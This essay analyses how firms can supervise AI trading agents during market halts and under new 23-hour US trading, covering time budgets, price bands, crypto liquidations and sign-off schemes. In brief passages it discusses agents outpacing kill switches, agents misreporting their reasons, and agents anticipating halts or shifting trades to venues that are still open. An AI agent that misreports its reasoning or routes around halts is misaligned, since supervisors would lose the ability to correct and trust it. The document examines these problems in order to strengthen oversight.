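### A budget for 15 minutes

A supervisor has several jobs to finish during a halt. The table gives rough estimates of how long they take at two imaginary firms. The first has rehearsed for a halt and keeps a person with authority at the desk. The second has competent staff but has never rehearsed. Apart from the Citigroup and Knight timings in the last column, the figures are guesses meant to show how the minutes add up.

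| Job | Rehearsed firm | Unrehearsed firm | What happened in real cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the firm's own agent is involved | 1 minute | 5 minutes | Citigroup's trader took about 10 |
| Find the cause | 4 | 15 | Knight's engineers failed to in 45 |
| Reach someone with authority | 1 | 5 | – |
| Decide what to do | 2 | 3 | – |
| Change the agent or switch it off | 1 | 4 | Citigroup's trader took about 3½ |
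| Check positions and prepare orders for the reopening auction | 4 | 6 | – |
| Total | 13 | 38 | – |

The rehearsed firm finishes with two minutes to spare. If every job took a quarter longer, it would miss the reopening. Firms can save time by doing some of these jobs at the same time, but each job can also fail altogether. If each of the six independently had a 90% chance of going to plan, all six would do so only 53% of the time.

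The unrehearsed firm can't finish in time, but it can skip the search for a cause and switch the agent off. That takes 17 minutes, so the agent still trades for the first two minutes after the halt.

Other pauses leave people very different amounts of time. In the next table, the agent takes 30 seconds to read the news and revise its plan, as in the earlier example.

| Length of pause | What the rehearsed firm can do | What the unrehearsed firm can do | Times one agent can revise its plan |
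|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |
| 5 minutes | Switch off the agent without finding the cause | Notice that its agent is involved | 10 |
| 15 minutes | Everything | Reach someone and decide, but not act in time | 30 |
| One night (17½ hours) | Everything, then rerun the agent on the day's data | Everything, if it can reach its staff | 2,100 |

A night is long enough to investigate almost any fault within one firm, but it may be too short for a fault that arises between firms. After the flash crash, the SEC needed about three months to assemble and analyse the order records for shares because every exchange kept them in its own format. Berman said a single audit trail of all orders would have saved most of that time. In 2012 the SEC adopted a rule requiring one, but the rule gave firms until 8 a.m. the next day to report. Such a trail can help people who investigate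 overnight, but not during a 15-minute halt.

### The agents' 15 minutes

The last column matters because a supervisor may be investigating a plan that the agent has already dropped. The rehearsed firm finds the cause five minutes into the halt and switches the agent off at nine minutes. The agent can revise its plan eight times in between, so the person with authority decides from an old diagnosis. By then, the agent might have corrected its own mistake or prepared a larger sale for the reopening.

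Experts from banks, technology companies and universities who advise the Bank of England through its AI Consortium have the same worry about speed, though they don't speak for the Bank. In February, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members discussed how agents may shorten decision times in ways that strain the usual means of escalation and control, including kill switches and circuit breakers. Escalation means passing a problem to someone with more authority, and each step takes minutes, which is longer than an agent needs to act.

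Some members asked whether any of this was new, since trading algorithms have been faster than people for years. Others replied that AI systems can respond differently to the same situation. Engineers who rerun an agent on the morning's data during a halt may therefore be unable to reproduce its mistake.

The consortium's minutes record opinions and give no measurements of escalation times. Its members repeatedly raised the limits of the human in the loop. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, likewise called human-in-the-loop requirements fundamentally at odds with agents and suggested supervision in proportion to risk. Banks would benefit from lighter requirements, but the earlier example of 300 actions supports UK Finance's point that checking every step is very difficult.

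AI could do the checking, since a language model can read an agent's log in seconds and propose a cause. If that cut the unrehearsed firm's search from 15 minutes to three, its total would fall from 38 minutes to 26, but the firm would still need to fix the slow phone calls and the awkward controls. Breeden would like central banks to use agents too, to combine many kinds of data and perhaps simulate the whole financial system.

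The supervisor may accept the proposed cause without checking it, as most of Skitka and colleagues' students did. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) record that members raised concerns in October 2025 about relying on language models to summarise documents when no person is accountable for the result. Members also found it hard to tell where performance is slipping in a chain of agents. A diagnostic model may miss the same problems as the trading agent. If both treat a forged press release as genuine, the diagnostic model will give a convincing report that the agent sold for a good reason.

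A supervisor can guard against this by checking a source outside the model. They can call the company about the forged press release, or check the broker's count of completed trades if a program is running away.

### Making a halt usable

Firms can save the most time by preparing before a halt. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record four steps that a group within the consortium proposed in June for handling failures in new AI systems. A firm would identify the type of failure, detect it from signals people can observe, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls prepared in advance.

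"Minimum evidence" is the most useful idea of the four, because a supervisor doesn't need the full story to choose between a few prepared responses. The minutes give no trading examples. A firm might fill in the steps like this:

| Type of failure | Signal | Minimum evidence | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted on false news | Heavy selling just after one report | A denial from the company | Cancel its orders, give it the correction, restart it with a smaller limit |
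| The agent is sending orders nobody wanted | Trades exceed the instructed amount | The broker's count of trades | Disconnect it until engineers find the fault |
| Many sound agents are selling together | Large imbalance at the exchange, nothing wrong in the log | The published imbalance and the fund's own limits | Let it continue, but sell more slowly |

The log has to show what the person reading it needs to know. Citigroup's trader needed to see the expected position beside the actual one. An agent's supervisor would also need to see the instruction the agent was following, the news it read just before it traded, and the orders it has waiting for the reopening. One consortium member thought that tracing a language model's reasoning could help. It could, but agents may misreport their reasons, so a separate system should record the orders and the news.

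A named person and a named deputy must each be able to decide alone. Citigroup's covering desk knew it had taken over the monitoring but did not act on the alerts. Whoever takes over should therefore have the authority to stop an agent and practice in doing so. Firms also need to decide what happens if neither person answers.

Keeping agents off until a named person restarts them, as suggested earlier, also solves much of the timing problem. The firm's systems could automatically suspend its agents as soon as a market-wide halt begins, cancel their waiting orders and save a copy of their plans. The plans would then stop changing while people read them, and the unrehearsed firm would no longer have to switch anything off within 15 minutes. If its review took 35 minutes, its agents would return 20 minutes after the market reopened.

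Suspending agents lowers the reopening price. In the earlier auction, it fell from $96.40 to $92.80 when five of the ten buyers were suspended. To limit the drop, a firm could let agents restart automatically if they pass a simple test, such as having sold less than 5% of their holdings in the half hour before the halt. If four of the five passed, nine buyers would share the 10,000 shares and the price would be $96. The test would miss an agent that was about to make its first mistake, and it would hold back some that had sold for good reasons. But people would spend their time on the agents most likely to have contributed to the fall.

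Agents that fail the test can return in stages. A named person might first record the likely cause and confirm that the firm knows its positions, then let the agent trade at a tenth of its usual size for half an hour. If the person can't find a cause, the firm could hand the agent's task to a simpler program or a human trader until the evening.

A firm cannot learn from any of this what the other firms have found. Consortium members wanted more standard reporting of AI incidents and more visibility across firms, mainly to learn from past failures. A much shorter report could be useful during the halt itself. If 30 firms told the exchange within five minutes that their agents had sold after reading the same article, the exchange's staff could ask the company about the article once and publish the answer before trading resumed.

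## What is lost and gained when markets stop closing

A firm that couldn't finish reviewing its agent during a 15-minute halt could usually finish overnight, while the exchanges were closed. Most of that overnight closure ended at 9 p.m. New York time on Sunday 6 December 2026, when Nasdaq, NYSE Arca, Cboe EDGX, MEMX and 24X began overnight sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Exchanges Launch 23-Hour Trading, Five Days a Week* (2026). Trading now runs from 9 p.m. on Sunday to 8 p.m. on Friday, with an hour's break at 8 p.m. from Monday to Thursday, according to the Cboe schedule in Hedgeweek's *Cboe receives SEC approval for 23x5 US equities trading*.

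Exchanges were already open before and after the regular session, at most from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. Compared with that 16-hour day, the change cuts the time they are closed each week from 88 hours to 53.

| | 16-hour day | 23/5 trading |
|---|---|---|
| Hours open per week | 80 | 115 |
| Hours closed per week | 88 | 53 |
| Gap between one weekday and the next | 8 hours | 1 hour |
| Weekend gap | 56 hours | 49 hours |

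Weeknights account for 28 of the 35 lost hours. The weekend is only seven hours shorter, so a firm that needs two days to find a fault can still have them, but only if the fault appears on a Friday.

### The case for staying open

Supporters of longer trading hours think investors should be able to act on news whenever it breaks. If a government announced tariffs at 10 p.m., someone who holds exporters' shares could sell that night instead of waiting until morning.

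The exchanges' main commercial reason for trading overnight is demand from investors in other time zones. The overnight session runs from 11 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Tokyo and Seoul during the American winter. Nasdaq executive Chuck Mack said more and more investors want to trade US shares during their own day, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). Nasdaq also pointed to the growth of automated trading when it asked the SEC for permission, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). SEC chairman Paul Atkins supported the change and spoke of bringing US shares into line with markets that already trade continuously, according to Markets Media's *SEC to Hold Roundtable on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading* (2026).

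Before exchanges offered overnight trading in US shares, brokers were already sending overnight orders to alternative trading systems, which are privately run venues that match buyers and sellers without being exchanges. Overnight prices on the exchanges appear in the same public data feeds as daytime prices. Dmitri Galinov, the founder of 24X, told the SEC that demand for US shares continues after the trading day ends and that the protections of a regulated exchange should too, according to JBizNews' *Overnight U.S. Stock Trading Push Hits Infrastructure Wall*. Galinov had an interest in making this argument because he wanted to open an exchange, but visible prices are an advantage, since regulators and rival traders can check public prices much more easily than private ones.

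The claim that longer hours will shrink opening gaps is weaker. Suppose a share closes at $100 and overnight news makes it worth $90. Without overnight trading, it opens at $90. With it, the price might pass through $97 and $94 on the way down, and an investor who is awake can sell at $94. But the buyer then takes the remaining $4 loss, and an investor who slept through the night still loses $10.

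Futures on the S&P 500 have traded for nearly 23 hours a day for years, yet US shares still opened far enough down to trigger halts on three mornings in March 2020. The night before each halt, the futures had fallen to their price limit, which was then 5%. They couldn't fall any further, so the rest of the drop came when the stock market opened.

### What a closing time is for

When a market closes for part of the day, buyers and sellers have to trade during the same hours. In the second quarter of 2026, trading between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. made up about 0.8% of the value of all US share trading, up from about 0.1% in 2021, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management figures reported in *US exchanges launch 23/5 trading in significant shift for markets* (Randall, 2026). An average hour overnight therefore had about a sixtieth of the trading of an average hour between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m.

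Trading is more expensive when so few people take part. Randall cites data from the trading firm Citadel Securities showing that the gap between the best bid and the best offer is about 3.1 times as wide at night for S&P 500 companies, and 2.6 times as wide for other shares. If the gap for an S&P 500 company is one cent by day, buying and later selling 1,000 shares costs $10 by day and about $31 at night.

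Most stocks barely trade overnight. In *Evolving Investor Protections for 24-Hour Trading*, Adrian Griffiths (2025) of the exchange MEMX examined April and May 2025 and found that the median stock that traded overnight had a volume of 288 shares a night, worth $8,465. Ten popular stocks and funds made up just under half of all overnight trading by value. In most of the others, one AI agent managing a modest portfolio could trade more than every other trader.

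Overnight volume is growing fast, though. An SEC staff report that Randall mentions found that an average of 144.6 million shares traded each night in August 2026, 359% more than a year earlier. Overnight trading's percentage of total dollar volume had only about doubled in the year to the second quarter. The periods differ, but the gap suggests that much of the growth was in low-priced shares, which are easier to manipulate.

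Closures also leave time for routine work. US share trades settle one business day after the trade, and firms use the evening to check that their records match those of their brokers and the clearing house. Investors have to find cash for margin calls while banks can send it. Engineers need time to install new software, test it, and remove it if something goes wrong, and they now have an hour on a weeknight. Markets with little scheduled repair time may still have to stop for unscheduled repairs. The futures exchange operator CME had to stop trading for about ten hours in November 2025 when a data centre's cooling system failed.

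The closing bell also gives people a regular time to check their positions. At 4 p.m. the exchanges run an auction and publish a closing price, funds value their holdings, and risk staff compare each position with what they expected. Citigroup's trader found the mistaken order through that comparison. EconoTimes reports that the 4 p.m. price keeps its official role, so firms will still do these daily checks. But positions may no longer stay fixed overnight. If an agent trades at 10 p.m., the figures a risk manager reads the next morning are out of date.

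Steve Sosnick, chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, told clients who didn't want to trade overnight to "feel free to get a good night's sleep", and Randall reports that Sosnick considers the change evolutionary. That is fair advice for a person with a retirement account, but it is harder for a firm to follow. When every exchange is closed, a firm can switch off its agents and examine them without falling behind its rivals, because they can't trade either. If it does this while exchanges are open, it risks missing a price or holding a falling share that others are selling.

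### What studies of closures found

The best-known evidence on closing hours comes from the second half of 1968, when the New York exchanges closed on most Wednesdays because clerks, who processed share certificates by hand, had fallen behind and needed time to catch up. Those Wednesdays were otherwise ordinary business days, and companies still issued news and the government still published statistics.

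Kenneth French and Richard Roll studied these Wednesdays and a few other exchange holidays in *Stock Return Variances* (1986). If news alone moved prices, the change from Tuesday's close to Thursday's close should have had about twice the variance of an ordinary one-day change, because it covered two days of news. The variance was only about 15% higher. For a share that typically moves 1% a day, that means a two-day move of about 1.07% instead of 1.41%.

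So trading itself produces much of the movement. French and Roll considered two explanations. Informed investors reveal what they know by trading, and investors also make mistakes and react to each other's mistakes. French and Roll attributed most of the effect to private information and estimated that pricing errors caused between 4% and 12% of daily variance. Michael Barclay, Robert Litzenberger and Jerold Warner reached a similar view in *Private Information, Trading Volume, and Stock-Return Variances* (1990), by studying the period when the Tokyo exchange opened for half a day on some Saturdays. They found that prices moved more over weekends with a Saturday session, and saw no sign that irrational trading was the reason.

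These results favour longer hours more than critics of overnight trading usually admit. If most of the additional movement reflects information, a closure mainly delays it. But the traders of 1968 had a full market whenever it was open. Barclay and Terrence Hendershott studied thin trading directly in *Price Discovery and Trading After Hours* (2003). They found that each trade outside regular hours carried more information than a daytime trade, but that prices were noisier and less efficient. A few well-informed traders can move a price towards the right level at night, though with more errors along the way.

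The evidence is less favorable on whether investors gain from longer hours. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean studied 66,465 US households from 1991 to 1996 in *Trading Is Hazardous to Your Wealth* (2000). The households that traded most earned 11.4% a year, while the market returned 17.9%. Ed deHaan and Andrew Glover studied trading hours more directly in *Market Access and Retail Investment Performance* (2024), comparing people on either side of US time-zone borders, for whom the same market is open at different points in the working day. Those with easier access to the open market did worse, apparently because they made more ill-judged short-term trades.

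Both studies are about people, who trade from boredom and overconfidence. An AI agent needn't share those faults, but one told to respond to news will find more occasions to trade in a 23-hour day, and at night it will pay about three times the usual gap between bid and offer on each trade. Its owner could therefore lose money through frequent trading, as people do.

### Price bands for the night

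Daytime price bands do not apply overnight, so the exchanges designed new ones. The SEC approved them on 5 August 2026 in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). The new bands apply from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. and start from two prices: the official close and the last trade of at least a standard lot before 7:45 p.m.

lowest permitted price = 80% of the lower of the two prices

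highest permitted price = 120% of the higher of the two prices

Suppose a share closes at $50, the company reports poor results, and the share is at $44 by 7:45 p.m. It may then trade anywhere between $35.20 and $60 all night, a wide range that runs from 20% below the 7:45 price to 36% above it. The exchanges used both the close and the 7:45 price to set the range because a 4 p.m. close can be badly out of date by 9 p.m.

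Low-priced shares have even wider limits. For a share that closed at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 away from the price it is measured from. A $10 share can trade between $7 and $13. A $2.50 share would have to fall below zero to reach its lower limit, so in practice it has none. For funds that aim for a multiple of an index's daily return, the 20% is multiplied by the same number.

During the day, a share stuck at the edge of its price band soon goes into an automatic halt, but at night it stays there, unable to trade beyond the limit. The exchange that lists the share may declare a halt if its staff judge it necessary, for example because orders keep arriving outside the band. Trading then can't resume before the overnight session ends at 4 a.m.

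The exchanges explain why in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). A daytime halt ends in an auction, and they expected too few traders at night for an auction to produce a good price. This is Greenwald and Stein's reasoning in reverse, since an auction is of little use when few buyers are available.

A halt at 10 p.m. would last at least six hours, while one at 3:30 a.m. would last only half an hour. Six hours is ample time for an investigation that a 15-minute halt would cut short. But in Chen and colleagues' model, this kind of lockout gave indebted investors the strongest reason to sell early. Traders can't calculate exactly when a halt will come, because a person decides, but an agent could learn that a pile of unfilled orders at the bottom of the band means a halt may be coming.

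The exchanges expect the bands to rarely matter. They estimated from the records of Blue Ocean, the largest private overnight venue, that on an average night the bands would affect no S&P 500 shares, about one other share or fund, and less than 0.1% of trading. Blue Ocean already rejected orders more than 20% from its own reference price, so its records couldn't show trades beyond that distance, and the exchanges counted trades more than 18% away instead. That substitute is reasonable for a quiet night, but averages are not much use for judging a safeguard meant for bad nights.

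Griffiths's figures cover April and May 2025. If large companies' shares had been kept within 10% of their 7:30 p.m. reference prices in those months, 97% of the affected trading would have come in the week of 7 April, when markets were falling on news of US tariffs. In the session dated 7 April, Tesla traded between 7.4% and 11.5% below its reference price. Its trades that night were fairly close to one another in price, but all were far from the reference price, which was out of date.

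Bands that move with trading would fix this, and the exchanges plan to introduce them in a second phase by the fourth quarter of 2027. They intend to study a period of overnight trading first and then propose the new bands, which may be narrower and may differ for large and small companies. The first phase lasts until then, and the SEC received no public comments on that phase.

No comparable rule covers the whole market at night, because the market-wide circuit breaker works only in the regular session. In a MEMX poll of staff at more than 20 trading firms and investors, 65% wanted a market-wide breaker outside regular hours. Griffiths explained in July 2025 that nobody calculates the S&P 500 index overnight, so the breaker would need a substitute, such as the price of a large fund that tracks the index. Clancy (2026) reported in *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading*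 that circuit breakers were still an open question in May 2026, and the SEC's August order dealt only with single shares.

| New York time | Hours | Price bands on shares | Automatic halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | 7 | Fixed, usually 20% or wider | None |
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | 5½ | None | None |
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | 6½ | Moving, usually 5% or 10% | Single shares and whole market |
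| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | 4 | None | None |
| 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. | 1 | Market closed | Market closed |

If every US share fell 15% between 10 p.m. and 3 a.m., none would reach a 20% limit and no rule would halt trading in them. Index futures would stop falling at 7%, which is now their overnight limit. Traders could then sell shares but not the futures they normally use to hedge them.

The bands also disappear at 4 a.m. The exchanges chose that hour so that prices could respond freely to the results companies often publish before the regular session. A share held at its lower limit since midnight can therefore fall below it then, more than five hours before the daytime safeguards begin and while most American supervisors are asleep.

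### Who is on duty

A firm that wants one qualified person watching its agents during all trading hours has to cover 115 hours a week instead of 80. At 40 hours each, that takes three people instead of two, not counting cover for illness or holidays. Adding a named deputy with equal authority doubles the number. Large banks can use staff in Tokyo or Singapore, who work during the New York night. But this arrangement can fail too, as the Citigroup case shows, where the desk covering for absent supervisors did not pass on its alerts.

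The private venues that ran overnight trading before December 2026 did not set a high standard of supervision. Blue Ocean had handled about 95% of overnight volume since it opened, according to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. FINRA fined it $550,000 for poor supervision. One employee did most of the monitoring, by hand, and the firm had no surveillance for spoofing, which is placing orders you intend to cancel in order to mislead other traders. Blue Ocean settled without admitting or denying the findings.

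The employee reviewed two reports once a week. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Alternative Trading System for AML and Supervision Failures*, the reports together flagged about 3,500 transactions, and the employee had little relevant training. Someone who spent a full 40-hour week on the reports would have had 41 seconds for each transaction. Blue Ocean began to introduce automated monitoring for spoofing in November 2025.

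The case concerned manipulation and money laundering, so it doesn't show how staff would have handled a crash, but an earlier episode does. On 5 August 2024, as Japanese shares suffered their worst fall since 1987, a rush of orders overwhelmed Blue Ocean and it stopped trading. South Korean brokers, whose customers relied on the venue to trade US shares during the Korean day, had to cancel trades worth about 630 billion won in some 90,000 accounts. Those customers were awake and watching, but they had no authority over a trading system in Florida. The Korean brokers did not restore the service for more than a year.

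Moving trading to regulated exchanges should improve this, because exchanges have surveillance departments and tested systems. Markets Media reported that the SEC put overnight surveillance on the agenda of its September roundtable. In a comment to the SEC, *24-Hour Access Without a 24-Hour Protection Gap*, independent researcher Amy Li (2026) supported longer hours on condition that regulators treat them as a change to the whole market and not only to each venue's timetable. An exchange can watch its own orders all night, but it can't make a fund keep someone at the desk who knows what the fund's agent is supposed to do.

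AI agents make this worse because a fund that used to stop trading when its traders went home at 6 p.m. can now have an agent trade all night at little additional cost. As a result, agents may do the largest share of the trading during the hours when they have the least supervision.

### Crypto, which never closes

Cryptocurrency markets trade around the clock, every day, and have no common circuit breaker. Many traders use perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of an asset, never expire, and allow heavy borrowing. To enforce the loans, the exchange's program closes a position when losses have used up nearly all of the deposit behind it. This is called a liquidation.

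Suppose a trader deposits $10,000 to hold $100,000 of bitcoin contracts, and the exchange liquidates the position when the remaining deposit falls to 1% of the position's value. A price drop of about 9% triggers liquidation. The exchange's program then sells the contracts, which lowers the price a little more and brings the next trader closer to liquidation. This works like portfolio insurance, except that the exchange applies the selling formula instead of the investor.

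On Friday 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened new tariffs on China in the morning and announced a rate of 100% shortly before 5 p.m. New York time. Over about a day, programs closed more than $19 billion of positions belonging to some 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. It was the largest wave of automatic closures on record. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value for a few minutes.

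| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday, about 4:50 p.m. | Trump announces the 100% tariff |
| About 5:20 p.m. | Many prices reach their lowest point |
| 5:36 to 6:16 p.m. | Three tokens used as deposits trade far below their usual value on Binance, the largest exchange |
| Sunday | Binance says it has paid $283 million to users who lost money because of those prices |

Most of the damage happened within half an hour, when it was nearly 11 p.m. in Paris and before six on Saturday morning in Seoul. Traders who happened to be looking could have added to their deposit if the exchange's website was responding, but anyone asleep or at dinner found out afterwards.

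Some exchanges also used a last resort called auto-deleveraging. When a liquidated position has lost more than its deposit and the exchange's reserve can't absorb the loss, a program closes the positions of traders on the winning side. This keeps the exchange solvent, but it can remove a trader's hedge. Someone who owned $1 million of a coin and had sold $1 million of futures to protect against a fall in its price might have the futures closed while the coin was still falling. The trading platform Hyperliquid, which accounted for more than half of the liquidations CoinGlass counted, used this procedure across ordinary accounts for the first time in more than two years.

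The programs worked as designed, and the largest exchanges survived. People had chosen the rules in advance and paid compensation afterwards, but there is little sign that anyone on the exchanges' side made a decision in between that changed the outcome. Binance later changed how it valued the affected tokens. Its program had used a price from a market with hardly any buyers, while the tokens traded at nearly their normal price elsewhere. Staff comparing prices across exchanges might have noticed the difference during a 15-minute pause.

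The S&P 500 fell 2.7% on Friday after the first threat. The US stock market's regular session had ended by the time of the second announcement, and the next one didn't start for almost 65 hours. Trump took a softer tone on Sunday, and the index rose 1.6% on Monday.

Bitcoin had recovered to about $115,000 by then, about 6% below where it had started. If the market had closed on Friday and reopened at that price, a trader who had bought at $122,000 and borrowed as in the example above would have survived. Closures protect some borrowers this way, but they expose lenders to losses because nobody can sell until the market reopens. If the trader had put down only $5,000 for the same position, the loss of about $5,700 would have used up the whole deposit, and the lender would have had to bear the remaining $700 or so.

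One weekend supports only limited conclusions. If Trump had raised the tariff again on Sunday, shares would have opened lower and their owners would have wished they could have sold on Friday night. Crypto traders also borrow far more than most shareholders. Limits on borrowing would have reduced the October losses without closing the market, while a nightly closure might have caused a small rush to repay debt every evening. The programs also followed fixed rules, so the episode doesn't show whether AI agents would have bought the half-price coins or joined the selling.

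### When the main exchange is shut

Even a full closure no longer stops people from trading on a company's prospects. In mid-2025 the crypto exchange Kraken began offering tokenised shares outside the US. The issuer of these digital tokens holds the real shares and promises that the tokens will track their value. Many of the tokens trade at weekends. Since October 2025, outside firms have been able to list perpetual futures on Hyperliquid, including some on US shares and indexes. These contracts trade at all hours. The New York Stock Exchange's owner said in January 2026 that it was building a platform for round-the-clock trading in tokenised shares, subject to approval.

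Prices on these markets can be badly wrong when the real shares aren't trading. A dealer who sells a token during stock market hours can buy the share to cover the risk. On a Saturday the dealer can't, and so quotes cautiously or not at all. In July 2025 one small order briefly pushed a token that tracked Amazon to more than 100 times the share's last closing price. An agent that treated that price as news about Amazon could have lost a lot of money trading on it.

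If a US exchange halts trading in a share because the company is about to announce something, a platform abroad doesn't have to halt trading in tokens or futures based on that share. Traders might then move there, much as they move to the smaller market in Subrahmanyam's model when they fear a halt. An AI agent with accounts on both could do this more easily than a person, and could sell a token within seconds of the halt.

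*Coordination of Circuit Breakers?* (2017), by Benjamin Clapham, Peter Gomber and Sven Panz, is the best test of whether trading moves to other venues when an exchange halts. It covers 2,337 volatility halts on Germany's main exchange, during which smaller venues could go on trading the same shares. Trading on the smaller venues fell sharply, and there was no sign that volatility had moved there. High-frequency traders seem to have been a major reason, because they rely on the main exchange's price to set their own and stepped back when it disappeared.

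This is reassuring for short halts in a market where everybody agrees on which price matters, but it probably applies less to a 49-hour weekend. The German traders knew the auction would come within minutes. Someone worried on a Saturday has to wait until Sunday night for a new price from the main exchange, and may accept a poor price on a thin market to be rid of the risk sooner.

Human oversight depends as much on how many places an agent must be stopped as on how many stay open. A fund might suspend its agent's connection to every US exchange but forget a crypto account it opened for weekend hedging. The imaginary fund whose kill switch missed its second broker would have the same problem here, and it may not be able to reach the crypto platform's support desk by phone.

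### What could replace the lost hours

Several arrangements could restore some of the benefits of closing without bringing back an eight-hour overnight close. Markets already use a few of them, usually for other reasons.

| Arrangement | What it offers people | Main weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily break | An hour in which positions stay still | Firms also need it for repairs | In use, 8 to 9 p.m. from Monday to Thursday |
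| Midday break | An hour or so during the working day | Other markets stay open | In use in Tokyo, Hong Kong and mainland China |
| Periodic auctions | A known interval in which to cancel an order | Thin at night | In use at intervals of seconds or less, longer intervals are only an idea |
| Agent-free hours | Time when agents' positions stay still | Hard to enforce | Only an idea, no major exchange has them |
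| Evening sign-off for each agent | A person must approve the next session | Costs money and missed trades | Only an idea, though any firm could adopt it |

A scheduled break has one clear advantage over a halt: its timing doesn't depend on prices, so heavy selling can't bring it closer. Traders who have borrowed may still sell before the break to cut their debts, but they can spread those sales over the day. The Chinese lunch break of 4 January 2016 shows the limits of scheduled breaks, since investors had 90 minutes to reflect and still sold when trading resumed.

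Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). An exchange would collect orders for perhaps a tenth of a second and then match them all at one price. They wanted to end the race to be a microsecond faster, but the interval is too short to help a human supervisor. European venues already run auctions of roughly this length alongside continuous trading, and the Taiwan exchange matched orders every few seconds before switching to continuous trading in March 2020.

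Auctions every 15 minutes would do more, because they would leave time to cancel a mistaken order before it became a trade. Suppose an agent sends an order to sell $5 million of shares at 1:02 a.m. because of a forged report. In a continuous market, the shares may be sold by 1:03. If the next auction is at 1:15, a supervisor who is awake has 13 minutes to catch the order before any shares are sold.

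Seven hours of trading would contain 28 such auctions. The median stock in Griffiths's sample would trade about ten shares in each, too few to find a sensible price. One or two auctions a night would suit most stocks better, with continuous trading only for the few that trade actively overnight. This would also make the overnight halt rule less awkward, because the exchange would have an auction to reopen with.

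Agent-free hours would let people and simple programs trade while AI agents waited. South Korea's sidecar, which suspends program trading for five minutes, shows that an exchange can stop one kind of order, but it relies on a definition that fits baskets of shares sent by computer. An agent is harder to define, and it could plan its trades at 8:55 p.m. and leave an ordinary algorithm to carry them out overnight. EU rules require firms to mark algorithmic orders and identify the algorithm, but the mark doesn't distinguish a language model from a ten-line formula. The AFM's proposed register of agents and their sponsors would help only on exchanges that adopted it, and agents could still trade on the others.

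Excluding agents from the overnight session could also hurt the people still trading in it. It would remove buyers, as happens when many firms use their kill switches at once, and the session already has very few. A milder rule would let agents cut positions overnight but not build new ones. This would prevent most runaway buying but would not stop agents from all selling together.

The evening sign-off needs no new exchange rule. At 8 p.m. the firm would suspend its agents, as it might in a market-wide halt, until a named person had compared each agent's positions with its instructions. In the rough time budget for a market halt, a rehearsed firm needed 13 minutes to find a fault and act on it, and an unrehearsed one needed 38. Both fit within the hour between 8 and 9 p.m., when no rival on a US exchange can take advantage of the pause. If the person isn't satisfied by 9 p.m., the agent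 misses that night's session, when less than 1% of trading takes place for now.
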